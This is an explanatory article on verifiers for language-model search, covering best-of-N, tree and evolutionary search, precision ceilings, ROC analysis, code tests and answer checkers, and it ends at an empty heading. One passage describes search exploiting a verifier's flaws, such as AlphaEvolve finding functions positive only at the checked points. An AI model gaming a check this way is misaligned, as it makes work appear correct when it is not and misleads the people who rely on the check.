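# Verifiers for Language-Model Search: Rule-Based Checkers, Test Execution, Embedding Similarity and LLM Judges

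## What a verifier does in a search

A verifier is any procedure that scores a proposed solution, or that accepts or rejects it. Language models sample text from a probability distribution, so a model usually gives different answers when asked the same question twice, and it may succeed on one attempt after failing on another. Developers therefore let a model try many times and keep the best result, which requires a verifier to tell good attempts from bad ones. They call this test-time scaling because it uses extra computation to answer a question rather than to train the model.

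Suppose a model writes four versions of a function that merges the overlapping intervals in a list, turning [1,3], [2,6], [8,10] into [1,6], [8,10].

- Version A sorts the intervals by starting point, walks through them, and extends the current interval whenever the next one starts before it ends or exactly where it ends.
- Version B does the same but forgets to sort, so it fails when the input is out of order.
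- Version C sorts, but on merging it takes the end of the newer interval instead of the larger of the two ends. It turns [1,10] and [2,3] into [1,3].
- Version D leaves [1,4] and [4,5] apart, which is a mistake only if touching intervals count as overlapping. The task did not say.

All four run without errors, and all four get the example right.

The model that writes the possible answers is the generator, and each answer is a candidate. Sometimes the verifier can compare a candidate with a reference answer, which is known to be correct. Usually it has no reference answer, since someone who already knew the answer would have little reason to search for it. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) define a generator G that maps a problem x to a distribution over responses r, and a verifier V that takes the pair (x, r) and returns 1 to accept or 0 to reject. They used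 problems with known answers but hid those answers from the verifier, so they could count its mistakes under realistic conditions.

### Where the verifier acts

The simplest search is best-of-N, which draws N candidates independently and submits the one the verifier ranks highest. The verifier ranks only finished candidates, so it has no influence on how the generator writes them. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested this on 23 sets of mathematics problems with N = 8. On average, at least one of the eight candidates was correct for 79.8% of problems, and the verifier picked a correct one for 72.7%. So for about 7% of problems, the generator produced a correct candidate but the verifier picked an incorrect one.

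A tree search uses the verifier earlier, to score partial solutions. The generator proposes several possible next steps, the verifier scores each, and the search continues along the promising branches. Beam search keeps a fixed number of top-scoring partial solutions at each step and drops the rest. Monte Carlo tree search picks a promising branch, adds a step, has the model continue to a finished answer, and passes that answer's score back up the branch. For the interval function, a verifier might reject a plan that never mentions sorting before the generator has written any code. This saves work, but some methods prune irreversibly, as *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes, and then one wrong rejection removes every solution that would have grown from that branch.

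How well tree search works depends on how well the verifier can judge unfinished work. None of the tree searches that Cinquin and colleagues ran beat best-of-N, although they generated considerably more text. Beam search reached 71.9%, about the same as best-of-N, while a greedy search that always expanded the highest-scoring partial solution reached only 46.0%. The verifier's scores correlated with eventual correctness at about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier. These results come from one 7-billion-parameter generator with one matching verifier, and a better scorer of early steps could change them.

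In guided revision, the verifier's output goes back to the generator, which uses it to try again. For example, a failed test showing that version C returned [1,3] for the input [1,10], [2,3] would almost pinpoint the bug. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) describes a loop of this kind for the Busy Beaver problem, which is to find the longest time a program of a given size can run before it halts. One language model drafts an informal proof, grades it for correctness and for clarity, and revises it based on its own criticism until both grades are perfect. The proof goes to Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, only after that.

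Revising a failed attempt can work less well than starting over, even when the verifier's feedback is useful. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026) tested this on difficult formal mathematics problems, with Lean as the verifier. Qwen3.6-27B solved 18 of 167 problems in four tries when shown only its own failed proof, and 40 when Lean's error message was added. It solved 45 when given neither, only an instruction to produce a correct proof. The likely cause is copying. With the failed proof in view, Qwen reproduced it in 16.6% of samples, and a smaller specialised prover did so in 60.8%. Over 64 attempts on a separate set of 11 problems, revision succeeded in 44.5% of Qwen's runs and fresh retries in 62.8%, but the difference is too uncertain to establish that retrying is better for Qwen. For the specialised prover, the figures were 24.5% and 75.3%, which is enough to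 establish that retrying is better for that model. One safeguard is to compare revisions with the original candidate before accepting them. The method in *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) keeps the candidate that the verifier first chose, generates alternatives from the verifier's judgments, and then selects again under the original criteria.

Evolutionary search applies the verifier to a whole population of programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) used AlphaEvolve, in which a language model rewrites programs and fixed code runs and scores each one. The better-scoring programs go into the prompts for the next generation. A database stores the population, ranks it by score or diversity, and deletes the surplus. Scoring a program can take longer than writing it. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes the evaluator as a frequent bottleneck,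 with time limits as long as 1,000 seconds per program. Evolutionary search isn't needed to get a correct interval function, but it would be a reasonable way to look for the fastest one.

### Four kinds of verifier

A rule-based verifier applies a fixed procedure to the candidate. It may compare a number with a reference answer, or check that every row, column and box of a Sudoku grid contains each digit once. This works perfectly for Sudoku because the rules fully define a correct solution. Lean is also a rule-based verifier, and a very strict one. Rules work less well when a correct answer can take many forms. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) gives the example of a simple text comparison that rejects "120 minutes" when the reference answer is "2 hours".

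Test execution runs the candidate on chosen inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. For the interval function, version B fails on an unsorted list and version C fails on a nested pair. To include a touching pair, the test writer has to decide what the task meant. All four versions would pass a suite containing only the original example.

Embedding similarity tries to compare meanings. A model assigns each text a vector, called an embedding, and the angle between two vectors measures how alike the texts are. Some models embed images in the same space, so the method works well for matching a picture to its caption. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) reports an image-generation search run with eight different verifiers, including CLIPScore, which works in this way. All eight improved on generation without search, and searching with each verifier gave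 the best result on that verifier's own measure, which is a reason not to grade a search with the score that guided it. For the interval function the method is close to useless, since versions A and C differ by one expression and their vectors would be nearly identical.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to assess candidates. It suits work for which nobody can write a rule or a test, such as an informal proof or the record of an AI agent's long task. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports better best-of-N selection on long agent tasks when the judge used a finer scale, scored each candidate repeatedly, and assessed each criterion separately. Developers often use the generator itself as the judge, which avoids the need for a second model but introduces self-preference, a tendency to rate its own outputs above others of equal quality.

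### What the verifier returns and what it inspects

*Search, Verify and Feedback* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts verifier outputs into binary verdicts, scores, rankings and text. The difference between a verdict and a ranking matters most in practice. A verifier that accepts or rejects can turn down every candidate, so the user learns that the search has failed. A ranking always puts some candidate first, so if version A were missing, the search would still submit B, C or D. Scores can be used to rank candidates or, if someone chooses a threshold, to accept or reject them.

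Evolutionary search needs graded scores, because it can't select among candidates that all score zero. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues searched for an arrangement of cylinders in which every pair touches. A continuous score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than a count of touching pairs, because it also rewarded near misses.

An outcome verifier checks only the final answer, while a process verifier checks the steps leading to it. When the verifier is a model trained to give scores, it is called an outcome reward model or a process reward model. Outcome checking takes less work, but it accepts right answers reached by wrong reasoning. Process checking can locate a mistake and guide a tree search, but training a model to do it requires labels for individual steps, and people label steps slowly. Many developers therefore automate the labelling by counting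 a step as correct if a language model, continuing from it, reaches the right final answer within a fixed number of tries. This measures whether the model can still reach the right answer after the step, which it may do even if the step is invalid.

### Counting a verifier's errors

In this invented example, the generator writes 200 versions of the interval function, and careful inspection shows that 50 are correct. A verifier then judges all 200.

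| | Correct candidates | Wrong candidates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Verifier rejects | 10 | 120 | 130 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts, here 30 of 150, or 20%. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, here 40 of 70, or 57%. Although the verifier classifies 80% of both correct and wrong candidates correctly, 43% of the programs it accepts are wrong, because wrong candidates outnumbered correct ones three to one at the start. The verifier still helps, since only 25% of the candidates were correct before filtering. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define verifier gain as precision minus the generator's unaided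 accuracy, which here is 57 minus 25, or 32 percentage points.

These rates all depend on the problems and the generator as well as the verifier. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models as both generators and verifiers. They found that verifiers recognise correct answers more reliably on easy problems and miss more errors when a stronger generator makes them. An error rate measured on one generator's candidates may therefore not hold for another's.

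Coverage is the probability that at least one of N candidates is correct. It doesn't depend on the verifier, so it can be calculated from the bottom row alone. If four of the 200 candidates are drawn at random, the chance that all four are wrong is C(150,4)/C(200,4), or 31%, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Coverage is therefore 69% at N = 4, and it rises to about 95% at N = 10. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) averaged coverage over many problems. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, they raised one 2024 model's coverage from 15.9% with a single attempt to 56% with 250. Average accuracy doesn't determine average coverage, however. A generator that is right on half its attempts at half of the problems, and never right on the rest, also has an accuracy of 25%, but its coverage can never exceed 50%.

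### Why checking can be easier than solving

A verifier is most useful in a search when recognising a solution is easier than finding one. Sudoku is the standard example. Known methods for solving large puzzles take time that grows exponentially with size, while checking a filled grid takes one pass over the cells. *RLVE* (2025) describes how to build such puzzles without writing a solver, by blanking out cells in a complete grid and checking any answer against the rules. Web research is somewhat similar. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) found that on most tasks models needed fewer tool calls to confirm an answer than to find one, and that the gap widened as tasks got harder. Finding a video game that meets five obscure conditions may take dozens of searches, but checking a named game takes about one search per condition.

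Other tasks offer much less of an advantage. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that verification helped most on Sudoku, logical satisfiability and mathematics. It helped less on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) suggests that verification may still have an edge there, since people and models can often recognise a name that they could not recall. The two findings are compatible, because recognition helps only when a model has partly learned the fact.

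The advantage also depends on the checking procedure. Freivalds' algorithm checks a matrix product by multiplying both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector, which catches errors with high probability and takes much less computation than redoing the multiplication. This is a shortcut for the checker, although Lu and colleagues give matrix multiplication as a task without one. A language model that redoes the multiplication gets no benefit from the shortcut.

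Checking an answer can be harder than producing one. When a question has exactly one right answer, anyone who can solve it can also check a candidate by comparing it with their own answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that this doesn't hold when there are many right answers, because the generator needs to find only one of them, while the verifier has to tell whether any given candidate is right. For example, any programmer can write a program that plainly halts, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts. The interval function is a milder example. Writing one good version is routine, but showing that an unfamiliar version works on every possible list may take longer than writing it.

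### Search and training

Much of the recent evidence on verifiers comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model produces answers, a verifier scores them, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. *FUSE* (2026) notes that search and reinforcement learning now both sample many answers and score them imperfectly. But *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the score in search as a temporary signal that guides work on one problem and leaves the weights unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the score changes the model for every later problem.

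Some findings about verifiers in training therefore apply directly to search. If a rule rejects "120 minutes" during training, it will reject the same string during a search. Findings about how errors build up apply less well. In training, a false acceptance makes similar answers more common, so a verifier flaw that at first affects few answers can come to affect many. In best-of-N, the generator doesn't change, so its thousandth candidate comes from the same distribution as its first and is no more likely to be wrongly accepted. A large N can still do damage, because more draws mean more chances that the verifier accepts some wrong candidate.

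Revision and evolutionary search fall between the two. The generator's weights stay fixed, but earlier scores enter the prompt and affect what it writes next. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) warns that a generator adapting to past scores can find candidates that exploit the verifier's weaknesses. An exploitable error is a false acceptance that the generator can learn to trigger. Georgiev and colleagues encountered several in AlphaEvolve. For example, when a problem required a function to be positive everywhere but the verifier checked only a finite set of points, the search could find functions that were positive at those points but not everywhere.

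## How a verifier's errors limit what search can achieve

Best-of-N succeeds only if the generator writes a correct candidate and the verifier picks it. Drawing more candidates raises coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, but it may do little to help the verifier pick correctly. Brown and colleagues measured both on 128 mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, using up to 10,000 answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. Coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.4% at 10,000. They then tried choosing answers without knowing the correct one, using reward models and majority voting, which submits the most common final answer. Over the same range, the largest gain from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly.

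Majority voting stops improving because extra samples only show more precisely which answer the generator gives most often. If the generator gives the right answer in 5% of samples and its most common wrong answer in 30%, coverage approaches 100% as samples accumulate, but the vote becomes more certain to choose that wrong answer. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, ran majority voting on the same released samples, and its accuracy levelled off near 43%. A verifier that examines each candidate separately can pick out a rare correct answer, but its own errors set a different limit.

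### The precision ceiling

Suppose the verifier accepts or rejects each candidate, and the search submits one of the accepted candidates at random. If the verifier accepts nothing, the search fails. For a given problem, p is the solve rate (the chance that one candidate is correct), t is the verifier's true positive rate, and f is its false positive rate.

A candidate is correct and accepted with probability a = tp, and wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). The verifier therefore accepts a candidate with probability s = a + f(1 − p), and its precision, the probability that an accepted candidate is correct, is a/s.

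The chance that the verifier rejects all N candidates is (1 − s)^N, so it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Because the candidates are independent, the submitted one is correct with probability a/s however many others the verifier accepted. Multiplying the two gives

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success rises towards a/s, the verifier's precision, but can't exceed it. Stopping at the first accepted candidate, with a limit of N draws, gives the same success as picking an accepted candidate at random, because the first is as likely to be correct as any other. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping this way without a limit takes 1/s draws on average.

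Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 5% of wrong ones. On a moderately hard problem, where 20% of candidates are correct, it accepts 22% of all candidates, and 18% of all candidates are both accepted and correct. The ceiling on search accuracy is therefore 18/22, or 82%. On a hard problem, where only 1% of candidates are correct, it accepts 5.85% of all candidates, and 0.9% are both accepted and correct, so the ceiling is 15%.

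| Candidates drawn | Coverage, p = 0.2 | Success, p = 0.2 | Coverage, p = 0.01 | Success, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 89% | 75% | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 82% | 63% | 15% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 82% | nearly 100% | 15% |

The verifier is the same in both cases, but its precision is lower on the hard problem because there are many more wrong candidates for it to accept. The odds that an accepted candidate is correct are p/(1 − p) multiplied by t/f, which is 18 here. At p = 0.2, the verifier raises the odds from 1 to 4 to 4.5 to 1. At p = 0.01, it raises them from 1 to 99 to only about 1 to 5.5. To reach 90% precision with t = 0.9, the verifier could accept at most 2.5% of wrong candidates on the first problem and about 0.1% on the second.

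On the hard problem, the generator needs 100 draws on average to write its first correct candidate, but the verifier accepts a candidate after about 17. A search that stops at the first acceptance will therefore usually submit a wrong answer before the generator has written a correct one.

False acceptances matter less in small searches. Iyengar proves that they lower the success rate by at most N × f × (1 − p), compared with a verifier that has the same t and never accepts a wrong candidate. With f = 0.001 and ten candidates, the loss is at most one percentage point. With 1,000 candidates, the bound doesn't rule out any loss, so the ceiling is more useful.

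The formula applies to one problem at a time. To predict the result on a whole benchmark, one has to apply it to each problem and average the results. Using average rates in the formula is misleading, just as using average accuracy to predict coverage is. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average MATH problem 27% of the time, which would give 96% coverage at ten attempts if all the problems were equally hard. Iyengar found 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. The formula also requires independent candidates, so it doesn't apply to revision or evolutionary search.

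### Why false acceptances do more damage

If a verifier never accepts a wrong candidate, its false rejections only increase the number of samples needed. With p = 0.2 and f = 0, lowering t from 0.9 to 0.45 doubles the average number of draws needed for an acceptance, from about 5.6 to 11. Every accepted candidate is still correct, so the maximum achievable accuracy stays at 100%.

When f is above zero, false rejections also lower the ceiling, because they remove correct candidates from the accepted pool and leave the wrong ones. They usually lower it much less than false acceptances do. With p = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the ceiling is 82%. Reducing t by ten percentage points lowers it to 80%, while raising f by ten points lowers it to 60%.

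Youden's index, a common measure of a classifier, is t − f, so it counts both kinds of error equally. Mukherjee and colleagues use it to write the gap between the ceiling and 100% as (1 − p) × (1 − (p/s)(t − f)), which simplifies to (1 − p)f/s. This gap is zero whenever f is zero, so the index alone doesn't rank verifiers for a large search. For example, a verifier with t = 0.85 and f = 0, one with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, and one with t = 1 and f = 0.15 all have an index of 0.85, but at p = 0.2 their ceilings are 100%, 82% and 63%.

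False rejections do hurt in two situations. One is a search with a single attempt, where the success rate is tp and so cannot exceed p. Iyengar tested an agent that fixes real software bugs, paired with a language model that estimates whether each fix is correct. Submitting every first attempt fixed 32.5% of the bugs. Submitting only those the model scored at 0.5 or higher fixed 25.1%, because the filter discarded correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt. This comparison treats no fix and a wrong fix as equally bad, so a user who would rather have no fix than a wrong one might still prefer the filter.

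The other is a verifier that rejects every correct answer the generator can write, as a strict text comparison might. Then t is zero for that problem, and more samples won't help.

*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) compares the effects of rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones. In its simulations, many problems share a budget of attempts, and a problem leaves the pool once the verifier accepts an answer to it. A scheduler that uses a related model's past results to choose the next problem can solve more problems than one that attempts each unsolved problem in turn. On MATH with Pythia-1.4B, a very weak model, the advantage was 11.1 percentage points with a perfect verifier. It was 12.1 points when the verifier rejected 20% of correct answers, but only 0.6 when it accepted 5% of wrong ones. On three other hard sets of problems, a 5% false positive rate left an advantage of at most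 0.3 points. The models solved these problems on only 1% to 9% of attempts, so wrong acceptances were at least about as common as correct answers, and they removed most of the hopeless problems from the pool. These results measure the benefit of scheduling rather than success itself, but wrong acceptances also limit how many problems search can solve.

If a verifier returns scores, its user can raise the acceptance threshold to accept fewer wrong candidates, at the risk of rejecting more correct ones. This helps only if the scores separate correct from wrong candidates, and on hard problems they often don't. Bae took 173 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved less than 30% of the time and allowed an average of two attempts per problem, taking the problems in turn. With a perfect verifier, the search would have solved 25.6% of them.

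| Reward model | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Problems solved | Problems given a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen PRM | 5% | 54% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Qwen PRM | 1% | 15% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| InternLM2 Reward 7B | 5% | 7% | 2.1% | 8.2% |
| InternLM2 Reward 7B | 1% | 2% | 0.5% | 2.1% |

Tightening the Qwen model's threshold made its acceptances only slightly more reliable and lost most of the solutions. The InternLM2 model accepted correct answers barely more often than wrong ones, so no threshold could have made it useful here. On hard questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, searches using either of the two reward models that Bae tried solved at most about 1%, compared with 23.3% for searches using a perfect verifier.

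### Submitting the top-scoring candidate

Many searches use no threshold and submit the candidate with the highest score. As the number of candidates, N, grows, the submitted candidate comes from an ever narrower band at the top of the score range. Success therefore depends on how often candidates in that band are correct, rather than on the precision of all the candidates a threshold would accept.

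Two hypothetical verifiers score candidates from 1 to 10 on a problem with p = 0.2. If the search accepts every candidate scoring 9 or 10, both verifiers have t = 0.9 and f = 0.05. They differ only in how they divide those candidates between 9 and 10.

| | Verifier P | Verifier Q |
|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates scoring 10 | 10% | 60% |
| Correct candidates scoring 9 | 80% | 30% |
| Wrong candidates scoring 10 | 4% | 0.5% |
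| Wrong candidates scoring 9 | 1% | 4.5% |
| Success with N = 2 | 33% | 34% |
| Success with N = 10 | 64% | 83% |
| Success with N = 100 | 39% | 97% |

Each of these success rates is an average of the share of candidates that are correct at each score, weighted by the chance that the score is the highest among the N candidates. For verifier P at N = 10, the highest score is 9 with probability 50% and 10 with probability 41%. Candidates scoring 9 are correct 95% of the time, but those scoring 10 are correct only 38% of the time. At N = 100, at least one candidate almost always scores 10, so success falls towards 38%. Verifier P gives its highest score mostly to a particular kind of wrong answer, and a larger search finds more of these answers.

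Iyengar proves that, as the number of attempts grows, success under top-score selection approaches the precision at the verifier's highest score. When scores are continuous, it approaches the limit of precision at the top of the range, if that limit exists. On real data, top-score selection can do better or worse than accept-or-reject selection. For the bug-fixing agent, submitting the highest-scoring of 16 attempts raised the share of bugs fixed by 4.4 percentage points over the best of three fixed thresholds. Weaver, which combines the scores of many weak verifiers, selected correct answers to 86% to 93% of problems from MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject judges. On GPQA, its top-scoring answers were right about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for selection using a single call to a judge.

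### What the ROC curve determines

In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) relate choosing the top-scoring answer to accepting answers whose scores pass a threshold. They use the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the verifier's true positive rate against its false positive rate as the threshold loosens. The curve starts at the origin, where the verifier accepts nothing, and ends at (1, 1), where it accepts everything. They prove that, for a given problem, the solve rate and this curve determine how well best-of-N works at every N.

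The proof counts the ways a wrong candidate can win. Take one wrong candidate, and let F be the share of wrong candidates that outscore it. The share of correct candidates that outscore it is then T(F), the height of the ROC curve at F. A newly drawn candidate scores lower with probability

ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)).

The wrong candidate wins if all N − 1 others score lower, which has probability ψ(F)^(N−1). F is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and any of the N candidates could be the wrong one that wins. Therefore

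success = 1 − N(1 − p) ∫ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF, with the integral running from 0 to 1.

With a perfect verifier, T is 1 everywhere and the expression becomes 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is coverage.

For two candidates, the only property of the curve that affects success is the area A under it, which is the chance that a random correct candidate outscores a random wrong one. The success rate is p² + 2p(1 − p)A. A is 0.91 for verifier P and 0.94 for verifier Q, so they perform almost equally at N = 2. For very large N, only the curve's slope m at the origin matters, which is the ratio t/f at the strictest thresholds. The success rate then approaches mp/(mp + 1 − p). The slope is 2.5 for P and 120 for Q, giving limits of 38% and 97%. If the strictest threshold accepts some correct candidates and no wrong ones, the limit is 100%.

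A small trial is therefore weak evidence of how a large search will perform. Dorner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, results up to any fixed N are compatible with the success rate eventually falling to zero or rising to 100%. They rule out a decline if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper as the threshold loosens. The curve is concave when candidates with higher scores are always at least as likely to be correct. Verifier P's curve is not concave, because candidates it scores 9 are more likely to be correct than those it scores 10.

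They also compare best-of-N with rejection sampling, which draws candidates one at a time and stops at the first whose score passes a threshold. If the curve is concave and both methods use the same number of samples on average, rejection sampling does at least as well, because it can stop once it finds a good candidate, whereas best-of-N always draws the full number. The advantage disappears in very large searches, where both methods approach the same limit. Rejection sampling is also harder to run in parallel, and the compute it uses varies from problem to problem.

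*ROC-n-reroll* reports experiments with Qwen3 and Llama models that sampled and scored 1,000 answers to each of a few mathematics questions. ROC curves estimated from these answers accurately predicted the success of both methods. The simulated searches used the same answers, so this confirms the mathematics more than it tests whether a curve will hold for new samples. The results on full benchmarks are more informative. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters did equally well with few samples, but a gap opened between them as the number of samples grew. The conference version, published at ICLR 2026, reaches the same conclusions.

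### Evidence from code tests

Finding a ceiling in practice requires a better verifier to check the first one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used this approach in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* for two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier. They counted a program as correct if it passed the full set of tests for its problem in HumanEval+ or MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same problems. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also cut off their decimals. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

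They used at least 200 programs per problem and model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They excluded 14 HumanEval problems and 29 MBPP problems on which some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones, and report that neither exclusion changed the results significantly. They also excluded 28 MBPP problems on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, because the extended tests seemed to be at fault. Excluding these 28 problems, if anything, makes the original tests look better than they are.

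Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. The share of a model's passing programs that are correct is its precision ceiling. For several weak models, this ceiling was lower than the single-attempt success rate of GPT-4o, then a leading model, so they could not match that rate using the original tests, however many attempts they made.

The best number of attempts also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Stroebl and colleagues assigned a value of 1 to submitting a correct program, a penalty to submitting a wrong one, and 0 when nothing passed. They averaged over 1,000 random orderings of each problem's 200 samples and did not count computation against the score. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, the best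 limit was zero, so it was better not to use the model at all. With small penalties, the best limit was much higher for some models, including Code Llama.

Later attempts are riskier because the problems still unsolved are increasingly the hard ones, even though each sample comes from the same distribution. Stroebl and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval with a simplified model in which 58% of problems are easy, with an 87% chance that each sample is correct, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. A program that passes on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time, but one that first passes on the second attempt is correct only 58% of the time, and on the third 42%. If a correct program gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, submitting is worthwhile only when the program is more than 80% likely to be correct, so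 in this simplified model the search should stop after one attempt.

Most of the incorrect programs that passed came from a minority of problems with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems, less than 90% of the passing programs were correct. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs for competitive programming problems from CodeContests and found that the errors were more concentrated. The public tests accepted no incorrect programs on most problems but accepted many on a few problems.

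An average false positive rate hides this difference, which can greatly change the ceiling. Suppose p = 0.01 and t = 0.9 on every problem. If the tests accept 5% of wrong programs on every problem, the ceiling is 15%. If they accept no wrong programs on nine problems out of ten and 50% of wrong programs on the tenth, the average rate is still 5%, but the ceiling is 90%. With 100 attempts per problem, success is about 15% in the first case and 54% in the second. So a developer may gain more by repairing the few worst test suites than by improving all of them slightly.

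### Why stronger models fool tests more often

Iyengar's analysis of the same HumanEval programs seems at first to contradict the finding about weak models. Across 17 models, the false positive rate rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation between ability and false positive rate was 0.97, and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but the HumanEval and MBPP results are a reanalysis of programs and test results that they released. New test runs on CodeContests gave the same ordering, though with only three models.

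The two results use different denominators. Iyengar divides the number of wrong programs that pass by the number of wrong programs, which gives the false positive rate f. Stroebl and colleagues divide it by the number of passing programs, which gives 1 minus the precision, although they also call this a false positive rate. A stronger model's wrong programs pass more often, but it writes so few of them that they make up a smaller share of its passing programs.

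For example, suppose a strong model has p = 0.9 and f = 0.31, a weak model has p = 0.1 and f = 0.015, and the tests accept every correct program. The false positive rates are Iyengar's for GPT-4o and Vicuna-7B, and the solve rates are invented. Out of 1,000 programs:

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs, all of which pass | 900 | 100 |
| Wrong programs | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 31 | 13.5 |
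| Precision | 97% | 88% |

The strong model has a higher maximum success rate, even though its wrong programs are about twenty times as likely to pass the tests as the weak model's. A single untested attempt by the strong model succeeds 90% of the time, which is more than the weak model can achieve with these tests and unlimited attempts.

A likely reason for the higher false positive rate is that a strong model's mistakes are subtler. A program that fails on one unusual input will pass many more test suites than one that misunderstands the task. This fits the earlier finding by Zhou and colleagues that verifiers miss more errors when a stronger generator makes them.

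The strong model's advantage depends on the problems being easy for it. On problems it solves only 10% of the time, precision falls to 26% if f stays at 0.31. Developers often give a new model harder problems than they gave its predecessor. Even if the tests were adequate for the old model, most of the programs they accept from the new one may be wrong.

Verifiers that return scores are easier to adjust than pass-or-fail tests. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score answers to MATH-500 from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. When Iyengar set the threshold separately for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did, about what chance would give. The reward models had scored all of the larger model's answers higher, whether right or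 wrong, and a stricter threshold for that model corrected the bias. A fixed set of pass-or-fail tests has no threshold to adjust, so the only remedy is better tests.

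## Checking candidates with rules and proof checkers

A rule-based verifier always returns the same verdict on the same candidate, so its errors don't average out over a search. Its error rate depends on what it compares the candidate with. An answer checker uses a reference answer, a constraint checker uses the conditions stated in the task, and a proof checker uses a formal statement.

### Matching a reference answer

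An answer checker typically works in five steps:

1. Extraction finds the final answer in the candidate's text. Many prompts ask for the answer in a box, which is a command in LaTeX, the notation in which models write formulas. Without a box, the checker may take the last number it finds, so "the probability is 1/2, as all 6 cases show" yields 6.
2. Normalisation removes differences that shouldn't matter, such as spaces, dollar signs and a final full stop.
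3. Text comparison accepts the candidate if the two strings are now identical.
4. Numeric comparison converts both answers to numbers and accepts the candidate if they are close enough. The tolerance may be relative, meaning a fixed fraction of the reference answer.
5. Symbolic comparison subtracts one expression from the other and accepts the candidate if algebra software can simplify the difference to zero. This step recognises that (x + 1)² equals x² + 2x + 1.

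Suppose a simple checker drops percent signs and units when it normalises.

| Reference | Candidate | After normalising | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2. | 1/2 and 1/2 | Accepted by text comparison |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1/2 and 0.5 | Fails text comparison, accepted by numeric comparison |
| 1/2 | 50% | 1/2 and 50 | Fails all three comparisons |
| 3 hours | 180 minutes | 3 and 180 | Fails all three comparisons |

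The last two candidates fail because normalisation removed information that later steps needed. This can also cause false acceptances, since "3 minutes" would match "3 hours". Reading 50% as 0.5 fixes the third row, but the candidate "50%" then fails when a question asks for a percentage and the reference is 50. A checker that tries both readings accepts "50%" in both cases, but it may also accept 0.5 when the answer is 50.

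A checker needs a conversion table to compare answers in different units, and sometimes it also needs the question. In an example from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the reference is π/4 and the candidate is 45°, which match because the question asks for an angle. No procedure can decide equality for every pair of formulas that mix polynomials with functions such as sine and absolute value, so symbolic checkers stop after a few seconds.

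Because a search on a new problem has no reference answer, developers use answer checkers mainly to score models on benchmarks and to train them on problems with known answers. A search that uses majority voting can still use the comparison steps to decide which candidates have the same answer. If the checker treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different, it splits the votes for the right answer, and a wrong answer may win.

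### How often answer checkers err

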